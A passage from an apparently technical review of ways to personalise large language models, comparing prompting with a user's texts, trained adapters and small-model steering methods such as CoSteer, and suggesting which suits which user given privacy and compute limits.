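CoSteer usually doesn't improve quality over putting the user's texts in the large model's prompt. On LongLaMP, the large model with those texts in its prompt outscored CoSteer on 34 of 45 scores. Seven of the 11 exceptions came from the pair in which a 7B model steered a 32B one, and amplifying the 32B model's own correction might have achieved as much. The strength of the large model's own correction can also be adjusted, so adjustable strength doesn't require a small model either.

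Steering reduces computation when the user's history is long, because only the small model has to read it. But a provider that holds the data can save computation more simply by retrieving a few relevant items, writing a short profile or using an adapter. None of these requires two extra predictions for every token.

A small model trained on thousands of texts might capture information about the user that doesn't fit in the large model's prompt. The prompt could then include a few relevant texts, while the small model's correction reflected the user's broader habits. The closest evidence is Salemi and Zamani's combination of retrieval and an adapter, which improved only slightly on retrieval alone and so suggests that the benefit would be modest. Researchers could test this directly by giving the large model the user's texts and measuring whether a fine-tuned small model's correction still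 improves the result.

Steering has a clearer role when a provider exposes logits but doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. A small personalised model can then partly replace an adapter, and the user can take it to another provider. Steering's role is less clear when the personal data is a record of the user's choices. Drift beat DPO when both had only 100 examples, but EXACT later predicted choices better than Drift by writing the inferred attributes into the large model's prompt.

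### Which option suits which user

Putting personal data in the large model's prompt is the best starting point for someone who trusts the provider with that data. It works with a single example and uses new data immediately. In Tan and colleagues' tests on long texts, a written profile did better on average than any adapter. A trained adapter makes more sense when the history is long, the user makes many requests and somebody can run the training. A service with many users might prefer generated adapters, if it first checks them against an empty profile. Weightless Fine-Tuning fits the narrower case of a developer who runs an open-weight model for many people who each write little.

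Steering with a prompted small model suits someone who won't upload their past writing but doesn't mind the provider seeing the new text. It is most useful when the device can run only a model of about 1B parameters and the task is long writing, which a model that small does poorly alone. SpecSteer is more practical over a slow connection. The large model alone may be better if the small model barely responds to the user's data, or if the Reddit results are typical for the kind of writing the user wants.

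A user who has a 7B or 8B model on their device should try that model alone first, with their texts in its prompt and perhaps some amplification. A small fine-tuned model is enough for sorting and rating. Steering doesn't protect the new text if that text is itself confidential, as a letter to a doctor might be, because the cloud receives every word.
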